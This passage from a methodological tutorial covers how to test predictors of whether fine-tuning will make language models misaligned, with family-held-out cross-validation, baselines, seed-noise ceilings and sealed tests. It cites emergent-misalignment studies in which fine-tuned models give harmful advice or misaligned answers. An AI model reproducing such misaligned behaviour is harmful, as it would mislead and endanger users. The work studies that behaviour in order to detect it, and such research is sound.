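The first version of the example showed that assuming random directions is too optimistic. If unrelated vectors have cosines of around ±0.11, the noise rises to 0.034, which is the value used in the table. The last column is for a weaker feature, such as the base model's activations on the data, with a cosine of 0.2 to the dataset's own vector and, in proportion, 0.12 to its siblings' vectors.

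| What the builder leaves out | Own term | Siblings' term | AUC with the dataset's own vector | AUC with the weaker feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.075 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| The dataset | 0 | 0.075 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| The family | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The two terms are for the dataset's own vector; for the weaker feature both are a fifth of the size.)

The AUC of 0.73 in this leave-one-dataset-out test comes entirely from siblings. It is slightly higher than the 0.70 that the same feature reached with 24 unrelated datasets and nothing held out.

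### A nested family-held-out test

A nested test remakes choices such as the layer each time a family leaves the training set, using one loop of hold-outs inside another. With six families and 48 candidate layers, it works as follows:

1. Set one family aside, along with its difference vectors, its outcomes and any worked examples or evaluation questions that came from it.
2. Set aside one of the remaining five families too. For every layer, recompute the averages, scales, selected features and direction from the other four families, and forecast the fifth.
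3. Repeat step 2 until each of the five has had its turn, and choose the layer with the best forecasts overall.
4. Choose any threshold from those same inner forecasts.
5. Rebuild the whole predictor at the chosen layer from all five families.
6. Forecast the family from step 1 and save the result.
7. Start again with the next family.

At the end, every dataset has one forecast from a predictor that used nothing from that dataset's family. Baygin and colleagues' formula gives the number of fits as 6 × (5 × 48 + 1) = 1,446. None of them needs new fine-tuning, and they take little compute if each fit only averages stored vectors. They are impractical if each fit requires a new search for features by steering models, as in the pipeline of Vetter and colleagues. In that case, a builder can choose the layer in advance based on unrelated work, which leaves six fits.

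The six rounds may choose different layers, which is fine because the test evaluates the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The builder runs steps 2 to 5 once more on all six families to produce the predictor that users will receive. If the chosen layers are scattered across the network, the choice probably reflects noise, and a fixed layer would be safer.

A family often has a single label, so the builder can't compute an AUC inside it and has to pool forecasts from different rounds. Each round used a slightly different training set, which can make the pooled AUC badly misleading.

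### When holding out pushes the score below chance

This example uses the same six families, with three positive and three negative coin tosses. Every pair of datasets from different families now has a cosine of 0.3, which represents the component that all fine-tuning shares. Siblings still have a cosine of 0.6, and there is still no signal.

Remove a positive family. The training set now has 8 positive and 12 negative datasets, so the common component no longer cancels, and each member of the removed family gets a score of about

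(8 − 12) × 0.3/24 = −0.05.

By the same reasoning, datasets in a removed negative family score +0.05. The noise is about 0.0035, so almost every positive dataset ranks below every negative one and the AUC is about 0.

Leaving out only the dataset gives the opposite result on the same vectors. A positive dataset then scores (3 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 − 12 × 0.3)/24 = +0.025 and a negative one −0.025, for an AUC of about 1. The predictor has no real skill on either known or new families, but a builder who compared the two tests might conclude that it works very well on known families and fails on new ones.

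The tilt can also hide a real signal. Suppose harmful datasets resemble one another, and so do harmless ones, so that two families have a cosine of 0.3 + s if they share a label and 0.3 if they don't. A held-out positive dataset then scores (8s − 1.2)/24, which is negative unless s is more than 0.15. At s = 0.1, the predictor is using a real pattern in the data, but this test would still give it an AUC close to 0.

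Taking the difference between the two class averages, as described earlier, also works here. The common component contributes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 however many datasets each average contains, so the held-out family has an expected score of zero when there is no signal. Siblings still leak under this formula if the builder leaves out only one dataset, so the builder also needs to hold out the whole family.

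Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that the problem is general. If N outcomes have the average μ, then removing an outcome y leaves a training set with the average

(Nμ − y)/(N − 1).

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the higher the held-out outcome, the lower the average of the training outcomes. The correlation between the two is exactly −1, whatever the data or the model. To show how much information the training average carries, Austin and colleagues built a dummy predictor that ignores its inputs and returns the negative of that average. It reached an AUC of 1 on random data.

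Real models usually show the reverse, because a model that finds little signal predicts close to the average of its training labels. Regularisation adds to this effect by penalising large weights, which pulls predictions towards that average. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, regularised logistic regression averaged 0.23, and it scored 0 with the strongest regularisation. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48. Fitting 5,120 activations to 24 datasets requires strong regularisation, which makes this bias a particular concern.

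Holding out a whole family of datasets shifts the training set's class balance more than holding out one dataset. If half of 24 datasets are positive, holding out one changes the positive share of the training set to 48% or 52%, while holding out a family of four with the same label changes it to 40% or 60%.

Nesting doesn't remove the bias, since Austin and colleagues also got below-chance scores from nested tests. The bias affects the inner loop too, where it favours settings with weaker regularisation. On real data, the effect was often small. When Austin and colleagues re-evaluated four published medical models with a corrected method, the AUCs rose by 0.005 to 0.021. On 49 public datasets cut to 50 rows each, the median AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81, with the biggest changes where the signal was weak.

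Austin and colleagues correct for this by removing one more training example, with the opposite label to the one held out, so that every training set has the same balance. With families, the builder would drop a random negative family whenever a positive one is held out, which leaves two of each. Holding out one positive and one negative family together has the same effect, and there are nine possible pairs here. Both options remove a third of the data from training in each round, so the difference of averages is preferable when the predictor is simple enough to use it. Austin and colleagues advise against subtracting the training average from the forecasts afterwards, because doing so inflated the scores of some models.

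### Tests with two sides

A fine-tuning run combines a dataset with a base model, and a test run can include one that the predictor saw in training and one that it didn't. Biologists who predict whether two proteins bind to each other have the same problem. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, divided test pairs into three classes according to whether both proteins appear in the training pairs (C1), only one does (C2), or neither does (C3).

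They tested seven methods on yeast and human proteins and found that performance differed significantly between the classes. Random splits did not reveal this, because more than 99% of the randomly chosen test pairs belonged to C1. They estimated that only 19.2% of all possible pairs of human proteins belong to C1, while 49.2% belong to C2 and 31.6% to C3. A score from a random split therefore measured performance on a class that contains about a fifth of the pairs a biologist might ask about.

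In later work on the same yeast pairs, the method in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* had an AUC of 0.82 in both ordinary cross-validation and C1, but 0.62 in C2 and 0.61 in C3. Nearly all of the drop occurred when one protein in the pair was unfamiliar. *SPRINT* compared five methods and found a further drop from C2 to C3, so a second unfamiliar protein can also lower performance.

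When the two members are different kinds of thing, C2 splits in two, and Park and Marcotte recommend reporting four scores. Suppose a builder has the six families of four datasets and has fine-tuned five base models on each dataset, making 120 runs. Holding out one family and one base model sorts the runs like this:

| | Known base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| Known dataset family | 80 runs | 20 runs |
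| New dataset family | 16 runs | 4 runs |

The builder fits the predictor on the 80 runs in the top left, holding out a few to score it on familiar pairs. The other three cells test it on a new family, a new model, or both. A common mistake is to fit on everything except the four runs in the bottom right. The training data then includes the new family on four other models and the new model on 20 other datasets, so neither is new. Repeating the split for all 30 combinations of family and model tests each of the 120 runs once as a fully new case.

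There is often a third side, the evaluation. In Krishna and colleagues' results table, eight models fine-tuned on data other than the coding dataset all scored between 20.5% and 22.5% on the coding test. Anyone who has seen those scores can forecast about 21.5% for the next dataset without examining it. On the Flipkart reviews, models trained on other data scored between 6% and 86%, so their average would be almost useless as a forecast.

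Chen and colleagues' main test holds out two of the three sides, the base model and the dataset. It trains on the 12 weaker models and tests on the five strongest, which is stricter than choosing models at random and closer to what a developer faces when a new model arrives. They also tried random choices of models and datasets, again holding out both, and the AUC stayed near 0.80, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one favorable split.

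Two limits remain. First, a new dataset in this benchmark may belong to the same family as a training dataset, because half of the datasets are versions of two text collections and a random draw would usually leave some versions in training. Second, every failure mode in the test also appears in training. This overlap is necessary because the predictor uses each failure mode's frequency in past runs. Chen and colleagues suggest withholding some failure modes as a future test.

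### Training a model to forecast its own fine-tuning

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program used a two-sided design to test whether a model can learn to predict how fine-tuning will change it. They wanted the model to answer as it would after training on a set of examples, without being trained on them.

To make one lesson, they took two subjects, such as career advice and financial advice. They fine-tuned the model on slightly harmful career advice, then asked it a financial question, such as how much to invest. It might tell the user to put everything into the stock market. They then gave the original model a prompt containing some of the career examples and the same question, and trained it to give the fine-tuned model's reply.

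The researchers split 100 subjects in half. They trained the predictor on the 2,500 pairs in which both the fine-tuning data and the question came from the first 50 subjects. That left three quadrants for testing: new fine-tuning data with familiar questions, familiar data with new questions, and both new. A language model graded every answer for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the RMSE between the predicted and actual grades.

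They compared the trained model with four references:

- the real fine-tuned models' answers, adjusted for the luck of which questions came up, as a limit on how good a forecast could be;
- real answers for the right question subject, shuffled among the fine-tuning subjects;
- real answers for the right fine-tuning subject, shuffled among the question subjects;
- the original model with the examples in its prompt and no special training.

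The two shuffled references are hard to beat because they use true outcomes that the predictor never receives. Beating them shows that the predictor has learned something about particular combinations of question and dataset, not just which questions tend to get bad answers or which datasets tend to do harm.

Prediction failed for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Both shuffled references had lower errors, largely because the predicted grades were spread quite differently from the real ones. Correlation ignores that difference in spread, and by that measure the predictor beat the reference that used only the fine-tuning subject but not the one that used only the question subject, which was nearly perfect. The choice of fine-tuning data therefore hardly affected this small model's answers, so any predictor had little to learn from the data.

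With 4 billion parameters, the trained model beat everything except the real answers in all three quadrants, including the one where both subjects were new.

The researchers point out that the held-out subjects were of the same kind as the training subjects. All 100 were areas of advice, and a person who had noticed the pattern in a few could probably extend it to the rest. They are one dataset family by the test of common origin. The both-new quadrant therefore provides strong evidence about a 101st area of bad advice, but little about insecure code or discharge letters.

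They therefore built a second collection from trivial preferences and beliefs, such as how someone apologises or how many books they read in a year. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also did well on these, although many of the effects were guessable. For instance, training a model to say its dream job is being an artist made it more likely to deal with stress through creative activities.

In one published example, a predictor was tested on a different kind of data from its training data. A 4-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on answers that used old German names for places, such as Danzig. It then answered "Poland" when asked which country suffers most from aggression, and "German" when asked for an aggressive country. The predictor, which was trained on unrelated subjects, predicted "Belgium" and "Montenegro". A single example is limited evidence, and the researchers couldn't properly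 test surprising effects because they failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### How strict the test should be

The strictest available split may not always be the best choice. Ecologists have argued for years about how strict a split should be, because they make maps from scattered field measurements and nearby places resemble each other. Some hold that test points must be far from training points. In one study of forest biomass in central Africa, the share of variation that the map explained ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on how the researchers tested it.

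In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue against forcing separation between training and test data. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, trained a model on 500 points drawn from it, and used the model to map the whole area. Because they knew the true value everywhere, they could compare each test's estimate of the error with the real error. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the points.

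When the points were spread over the whole area, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased. The two methods that kept test points away from training points overestimated the error, and the one that dropped all training points within 350 kilometres of the test point overestimated it severely. Most places on the map had a training point nearby, so these methods tested harder predictions than the map usually required. When the points were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, because each test point had close neighbours in the training set and most places on the map didn't.

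Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reran the experiment with more arrangements of points and concluded that each camp is right about some cases. They recommend matching the test to the use by measuring how far the places to be mapped lie from their nearest training points, then choosing folds so that test points lie at similar distances from theirs. This gave reliable estimates in every arrangement except the most extreme, where the model had to map an entirely new region and even the strict tests were too optimistic.

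A table of fine-tuning runs usually looks like the clustered case, with many versions of a few sources. Random splits will then overstate accuracy for anyone who brings a new kind of data. But if users mostly bring new versions of known datasets, the objection of Wadoux and colleagues holds, and testing only on held-out families will understate accuracy. Suppose four in five of the users' datasets are new versions of known ones, and the predictor's RMSE on these is 2 points. The rest come from new families, where the RMSE is 8. The average squared error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16, so the RMSE across all users is 4 points, whereas a random split would give about 2 and a family-held-out test about 8. If the builder publishes both scores, users with a different mix can calculate their own RMSE in the same way.

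Distance matching is harder for datasets than for places because nobody has established a measure of distance between datasets that tracks how hard it is to forecast fine-tuning results on one from results on another. Grouping datasets by origin is cruder, but it relies on records rather than an unproven measure.

Wadoux and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by measuring a random sample of the places to be mapped. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could similarly pick 50 datasets at random from those its customers uploaded last quarter, fine-tune on each and compare the outcomes with the forecasts. The result would be unbiased for that population of datasets and would require no decision about families, but it would take 50 new runs and would go out of date if customers started to upload different data.

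The hospital has no such sample, so it should ask the vendor for the score on new dataset families when the hospital's base model is among the known ones. Even that score may be too optimistic if discharge letters differ from every family in the vendor's table by more than those families differ from one another. The hospital would then be like the mapmaker with an entirely new region, and Linnenbrink and colleagues would advise against relying on the forecast at all.

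## Choosing baselines and stating the uncertainty

Holding out whole families prevents a predictor from relying on relatives of the test datasets, but the predictor can still score well without forecasting the dataset's effect. Some evaluation questions draw bad answers from almost any misaligned model, some base models are easier to misalign than others, and some training settings change a model more. A predictor that uses only these factors can't help anyone choose between two datasets, because it gives both the same forecast. The builder therefore has to compare the predictor with simple baselines and work out how much of any advantage could be luck.

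### A high correlation from the wrong source

Cancer researchers build programs that predict how strongly a drug will suppress different cancer cell lines. A doctor mostly wants to know which patients a given drug will help, so the program should rank the cell lines correctly for that drug. Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, showed that the field's usual measure, a single correlation over all pairs of drugs and cell lines, mostly reflects how well a program separates potent drugs from weak ones. A baseline that predicted each drug's true average for every cell line scored 0.837, although it can't rank cell lines for any drug. Published programs had levelled off at about 0.51 on new drugs.

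Heo splits the overall correlation into two parts:

overall r ≈ w₁ × r(between drugs) + w₂ × r(within drugs).

The weights depend on how much of the variation is between drugs and how much is within them. The square of 0.837 is 0.70, so about 70% of the variation was between drugs. Within single drugs, a linear model given no information about the drug had an average correlation of 0.645. Adding either a description of the drug's chemical structure or 2,048 random numbers raised this to 0.646.

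Leakage had inflated some published scores too. One program, PASO, had a reported correlation of 0.745, but its code used the test set to choose which version of the model to keep. In Heo's reproduction, this added 0.04 to the average score, and reporting only the best of ten folds added another 0.20. According to *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers*, an audit of 32 methods in this field confirmed leakage in 23, which together had over 3,000 citations. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* reports that deep-learning models barely beat a naive model that uses only the average effects of the drug and the cell line.

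A predictor of fine-tuning outcomes can get a misleading score in the same way. Suppose a builder forecasts the rate of misaligned answers for 24 datasets on each of 50 questions. The questions' average rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, while the rates for a single question have a standard deviation of 10 points across datasets. Someone who knows only the question averages would score

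r = 30/√(30² + 10²) = 0.95

over the 1,200 pairs without looking at any dataset. The builder can avoid this by computing the correlation across datasets separately for each question and then averaging. If users care only about the overall rate, the builder can average over the questions first.

### Forecasting questions instead of datasets

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* shows how well harmlessness scores can be predicted from the question alone. The researchers fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, then rated the harmlessness of their answers from 0 to 100. They used either 320 questions about harmful subjects or 1,414 ordinary user questions, with at least 50 answers per question. To predict a question's average score, they ran the question through the model from before this fine-tuning, projected the activations onto 150 random directions,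 and fitted a lasso regression to the squared projections.

The regressions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation among held-out questions. Their RMSE was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always predicting the mean. Such predictions could help an evaluator find questions that a misaligned model will answer badly. But each regression concerns a single fine-tuned model, so the result can't show whether the method would work on a new dataset. The directions were also random, so a predictor doesn't need features related to misalignment to do well on this task.

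### A persona subspace fixed before fine-tuning

Mohammed Nadaf's study, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids the circular term by extracting its directions from a model before it is misaligned. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers under neutral instructions. He then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and harmful, and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious and helpful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflects the description of the writer.

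He did this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept four directions per field. The subspaces from different fields overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008. He saved the directions before training any of the models he tested them on.

The earlier result, in which removing these directions during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, is therefore not circular. Adding the leading direction to the original model's activations also raised misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. The removal may have eliminated the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than something specific to broad misalignment.

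The study also includes a forecast, which uses gradients and not the persona subspace. For each question q, Nadaf took one misaligned and one aligned answer and defined the margin M(q) as the log-probability of the first minus that of the second. He then calculated how the first step of fine-tuning on dataset D would change the margin:

forecast(q, D) = ∇M(q) · u(D), where u(D) = −sign(∇L(D)).

Here L(D) is the training loss on 64 examples, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and u(D) is the direction of the optimizer's first step. A positive number means the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

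He fine-tuned the model on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and on the educational version, with three seeds each, and measured the margins at six points up to step 375. Across 75 prompts, the forecasts correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was already there at step 20 and barely changed afterwards.

Most of this correlation comes from differences between the questions, because some margins are easier to move whatever the dataset. The forecasts for the two datasets correlate with each other at 0.99, and a forecast made from one dataset predicted the changes under the other nearly as well. In Nadaf's words, the correlation shows "which probes move, not which dataset moves them". The experiment couldn't have tested whether the forecasts can predict differences between datasets anyway, because it used only two closely related ones.

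There was a small difference between the datasets. The first step on insecure code pushed towards misaligned answers more than the educational version did for 69% of the prompts, and the average difference was about 7% of the push the two had in common. The 95% interval excludes zero. But other text pushed harder than either:

| Source of the weight change | Average cosine with the gradient of the margin |
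|---|---|
| First step on insecure code with the answers shuffled among the prompts | 0.0317 |
| First step on ordinary chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on the educational version | 0.0179 |
| Whole fine-tuning of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Anyone who ranked datasets by this measure would conclude that ordinary chat is more dangerous than insecure code.

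The models' answers also didn't show the difference between the two code datasets. For each run, a judge model rated 400 answers to eight standard questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so more often, 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. With only eight questions the intervals are wide, so this is weak evidence that the order is reversed. But someone who used the gradient to choose the safer dataset would have chosen the one that led to more misaligned answers.

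### The baselines to beat

| Baseline | Forecast | What a predictor shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | the average of the training runs | It has learned something that varies between runs. |
| No change | the base model's rate before fine-tuning | It can forecast the change as well as the starting point. |
| Question mean | the question's average over other datasets | It has learned more than which questions go badly. |
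| Family mean | the average of the dataset's siblings | It can tell apart versions of a dataset. |
| Size and settings | a regression on the number of examples, learning rate, steps and LoRA rank | It uses the content of the data. |
| Language-model reader | a strong model's estimate from a sample of the data | The source models add something that reading doesn't. |

The builder should compute each baseline from the same training runs as the predictor and test it on the same held-out runs. To score the mean outcome, the builder needs a measure such as RMSE, because the mean's correlation with the outcomes in a leave-one-out test is −1, as explained earlier. A family mean can be computed only when the training set contains siblings of the held-out run. It is the main baseline for a leave-one-dataset-out test and for a random split such as TuneAhead's. For TuneAhead, predicting each score from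 the average of the source's other versions would give a useful comparison for the RMSE of 1.47.

Training settings are easy to overlook. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained one model on the same risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. The runs that fitted the data more closely were more misaligned, and the correlation between training loss and alignment score reached 0.84 on the 320 harmfulness questions. A builder can't know the final loss in advance but does know the learning rate, and under one type of schedule, runs with the same learning rate had very similar losses. If a builder trained the harmful datasets at a higher learning rate than the harmless ones, a predictor could separate them without learning anything about the data.

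The most demanding baseline in practice is the reader, a language model asked about the dataset, because anyone can use it without fine-tuning anything. It beat machine-learning researchers on the DSSE-1 datasets. The builder should use a current frontier model and tune its prompt as carefully as the predictor's settings. Adding past outcomes to the prompt makes the baseline stronger, provided they come only from training families.

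The builder can test whether the predictor adds anything to the combined baselines by fitting one regression on the baselines' forecasts and another that also includes the predictor's, then comparing their errors on held-out families. The shuffled references in the self-prediction experiment had a similar purpose.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

Baselines show how much a predictor adds, but a faulty test can inflate its advantage over them. To check for faults, the builder can rerun the whole pipeline a few hundred times, shuffling the outcomes each time. The average AUC should be close to 0.5. An average of 0.7 would mean that the pipeline scores well even when the predictor has no real relationship to the outcomes.

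The rerun has to include every step that uses the outcomes. In the earlier example of 24 datasets with coin-flip labels, a builder who picks the best of 48 layers would get an AUC of about 0.77 from a useless predictor if the layers were independent. If the builder keeps that layer and only then shuffles the labels, the shuffled scores centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and 0.77 appears to have a p-value of about 0.01. If the builder chooses the layer again after each shuffle, the shuffled scores also centre on 0.77, so the original score no longer looks significant.

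*The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* shows how much leakage can inflate results on real data. The researchers predicted attention problems from maps of brain connections. The correlation was 0.01 when they chose features using only the training data, but rose to 0.48 when they used all the data to choose them.

The builder should also shuffle labels by whole family, so that siblings that shared a label still do. In the earlier example with six families of four, leaving out one dataset at a time gave an AUC of 0.73 from siblings alone. Shuffling labels among the 24 datasets would break the link between siblings and give scores of around 0.5, so 0.73 would look like a real result. Shuffling among the six families preserves the leak and gives about 0.73 again, so the builder can detect the leak.

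Shuffling the outcomes can't detect every leak. If a language model was exposed to the published outcomes, or an input exists only after fine-tuning on the candidate dataset, the leaked information matches the true outcomes but not the shuffled ones, so the shuffled scores wouldn't reveal the leak.

The other control, which replaces the predictor's direction with a random one, is easy to make too weak. In Nadaf's table, insecure code scores nearly 7,000 times as high as a random direction, but so does all the other real text, including harmless chat. Random directions in thousands or billions of dimensions are almost unrelated to anything a model does, so beating them proves little. The direction the pipeline produces from shuffled labels is a better control, because it is built from real difference vectors and contains whatever they have in common.

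Random controls should also match the real direction in the ways that could affect the result. The random subspace that Nadaf removed during fine-tuning had the same number of directions in the same layers as the persona subspace, but he didn't match how much of the model's activations lay along it. Removing a subspace that contains little of the activations would have little effect anyway. He also drew only one random subspace, so his intervals don't show how much the result would vary between draws.

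A model fine-tuned on matched harmless data is often a more informative baseline. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four fields and another on the same amount of harmless data, also from four fields. The log-probability of the misaligned answers rose by 128 on average with the bad data and by 115 with the harmless data, so most of the rise did not depend on the data being bad. The judged answers separated the two models much more clearly, with 26.9% misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data.

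### Counting families instead of runs

If 300 test runs come from six families, a claim about new families rests on only six examples. Suppose three families cause misalignment and three don't. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to assign the labels. The one-sided p-value is the share of these assignments that would score at least as well as the true one, so even a perfect predictor can't get below 1/20, or 0.05.

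| Families, half with each label | Possible labelings | Smallest p-value, forecasts fixed | Smallest p-value, predictor rebuilt each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The third column applies to forecasts that don't depend on the labels, such as those of a language model that only reads the data. A predictor fitted to the labels has to be refitted for each labeling, which usually doubles the smallest possible p-value. Swapping every label reverses the difference between the class averages, so the forecasts reverse too and the AUC stays the same. The true labeling therefore always ties with its mirror image, and six families can never give a p-value below 0.10.

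Nadaf faced the same kind of limit when he tested whether the persona subspace was distinct from a writing-style subspace. He had four subspaces of each type, which can be relabeled in 70 ways. Randomly sampling these relabelings gave a p-value of 0.0149 for writing style and 0.0089 in a similar comparison with subject matter. The second is below the minimum possible with 70 relabelings, so he treated both as at the limit.

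More runs from the same families add little. If there are n runs in equal families of m, and the errors of two runs in a family have a correlation of ρ, the runs are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 runs, six families and ρ = 0.5, this is 11.8. Doubling the number of runs in each family raises it to only 11.9. Spreading the original 300 runs over 30 families would raise it to 55.

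To put an interval around a score, the builder can resample whole families:

1. Save the forecast for every run from the family-held-out test.
2. Draw six families at random with replacement, and take all the runs of each family drawn.
3. Compute the predictor's error and the baseline's error on those runs, and subtract.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose the predictor lowers the average squared error, compared with the baseline, by 9, 7, 4, 3, −1 and −4 in six families of 50 runs each. The average reduction is 3. If the reductions for individual runs have a standard deviation of 10, treating all 300 runs as independent gives an interval of 1.9 to 4.1, and the predictor seems clearly better. Resampling families gives roughly −0.5 to 6.5. Even this interval is too narrow, as resampling intervals usually are with so few groups. An interval based on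 the t-distribution, which accounts for having only six values, is −2.1 to 8.1.

The builder should resample the saved forecasts rather than rerun cross-validation on the resampled table, because a family drawn twice could land in both the training and test sets and reintroduce the leak. About one resample in 32 will contain only one label, which leaves the AUC undefined, so it is better to resample the positive and negative families separately.

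The choice of unit can change a conclusion. One of Nadaf's experiments restricted where fine-tuning could change the weights. The reduction in the margin had a p-value of 0.033 when he counted 195 pairs of answers separately and 0.052 when he grouped the pairs by prompt, even though the estimated effect was larger with grouping.

### The ceiling set by training seeds

Two runs with the same base model, dataset and settings can have different outcomes, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the examples. Even a perfect predictor would therefore miss by some amount. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, treat the outcome R as random and split the smallest possible squared error into two parts. If I(c) is the information available after c steps of training, and I(∞) is the complete record of training, the error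 is

E[Var(R | I(c))] = E[Var(R | I(∞))] + E[Var(R | I(c)) − Var(R | I(∞))].

The first part of the uncertainty remains even with the complete record of the run, while the second shrinks as the forecast uses more of that record. Most variation between seeds belongs in the second part, because the complete record shows how that particular run turned out. A forecast made without any data from the run includes both parts.

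For such a forecaster, the best possible forecast is the average outcome over all seeds. Its average squared error is the variance between seeds, σ²(seed). If σ²(total) is the variance of all the outcomes in the test, the limits are

smallest RMSE = σ(seed), largest r = √(1 − σ²(seed)/σ²(total)).

To estimate σ²(seed), the builder can train twice on some of the datasets, square the difference between each pair of outcomes, average the squares, and halve the result. Nadaf's runs give a rough example. At step 375, the three insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 5.25%, 4.25% and 2.25% of the time, and the three educational ones 6%, 8% and 7.75%. The standard deviation within each group is about 1.3 points. Much of that could come from judging only 400 answers per run, but this noise also limits a forecaster's accuracy. An RMSE of 0.5 points on many runs like these would be implausibly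 low.

A similar limit applies to yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose half the datasets cause misalignment with 80% of seeds and the other half with 20%. A forecaster that knew these probabilities exactly would have an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.16, so a reported AUC of 0.95 would need an explanation.

The correlation between two repeats of a measurement is too low a ceiling for a forecast's score, because both repeats contain noise and a perfect forecast contains none. Heo sets the ceiling this way, using two versions of a drug screen whose results correlated at 0.754 on average for nine drugs. If the two screens were equally noisy, a perfect forecast would correlate with either at √0.754 = 0.87. Heo trained only on drugs that act on the protein EGFR and got a correlation of 0.799 on further drugs of that type, which is not suspicious merely because it exceeds 0.754.

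If a score exceeds the correct ceiling by more than the uncertainty between families can explain, the predictor must have information about the particular runs in the test, including the random effects of their seeds. The most likely source is a difference vector taken from the test run. Another is a choice of seed or checkpoint based on the test score. The builder can check for this by training on the same datasets with new seeds and scoring the old forecasts against the new runs. If the forecasts fit the old runs better than the new ones, the pipeline has leaked something about the old runs.

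A builder can legitimately beat this ceiling by using measurements from the start of the run, as TuneAhead does with the first 100 steps. How much this helps depends on the task. Luo, Wang and Tang trained with 1,500 seeds for each task and length of early training, and measured how quickly the spread between runs narrowed. It narrowed almost at once for sentiment classification and slowly for arithmetic problems, but stayed wide for tasks with noisy labels. Because this spread is a stand-in for the error of an ideal forecaster, the results show which tasks become predictable early but don't give a ceiling that a builder could use for another table of runs.

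A score below the ceiling can still reflect leakage. A predictor that has memorized the average outcome of a dataset's siblings could get close to the ceiling, without exceeding it, even with no information about individual seeds.

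## Freezing predictions and testing on new fine-tuning runs

Even with a correct split, a score stays unbiased only if the held-out outcomes don't influence the builder's choices. Suppose a builder runs a family-held-out test, dislikes the AUC, switches from average activations to last-token activations, and keeps the change because the score goes up. The builder has used the held-out outcomes to choose the predictor, even though the code never fitted anything to those families. After months of this on the same few dozen datasets, the score partly measures how well the builder has tuned the predictor to those datasets. A sealed test avoids this because the builder fixes the predictor and its forecasts before anyone produces or sees the outcomes.

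### How a good split wears out

Suppose 24 unrelated datasets have coin-flip outcomes, and a builder tries 100 worthless features, each of which gives a yes-or-no forecast for every dataset. By luck, the best feature will be right for about 18 of the 24. The builder might then reverse the features that are right less than half the time and let all 100 vote. After the reversal, the features are right about 58% of the time on average. These small lucky advantages add up, so the majority vote is right for about 23 of the 24. On new datasets, it would be right half the time.

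The usual correction for multiple tries doesn't help here. To measure the accuracy of T models to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, a builder who chose all the models in advance needs

n ≥ ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²)

independent test cases. For 100 models, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 415 cases. But the vote wasn't one of the 100 models. The test outcomes determined which features the builder reversed, so the vote is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. According to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), the formula fails whenever a new model depends on earlier test results. A fresh test set for every model would restore the guarantee, but would take 100 times as many cases, or about 41,500. When the claim is about new dataset families, each case is a family, so nobody could collect enough.

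*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows how to reuse one holdout set many times by adding noise and limiting what each answer reveals. With a few dozen families, the noise would probably hide any real effect. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a simpler method, where researchers explore freely on one set and confirm their findings on another. For predictors of fine-tuning outcomes, the confirmation set can be runs that haven't been done yet.

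A whole field can also reuse a pool of datasets until it no longer provides a fair test of new predictors. Most people who build misalignment predictors already know the results of fine-tuning on insecure code and bad medical advice, and they choose methods with those results in mind.

### The steps of a sealed test

1. Freeze everything that affects the score, including the code, features, thresholds, baselines, scoring script and rules for excluding a run. Publish a hash of these files.
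2. Ask someone who didn't build the predictor to supply datasets from new families.
3. Run the frozen predictor and the baselines on the datasets, save every forecast, and publish a hash of the forecasts with an outside timestamp.
4. Have the supplier fine-tune on the datasets and measure the outcomes.
5. Run the scoring script once.
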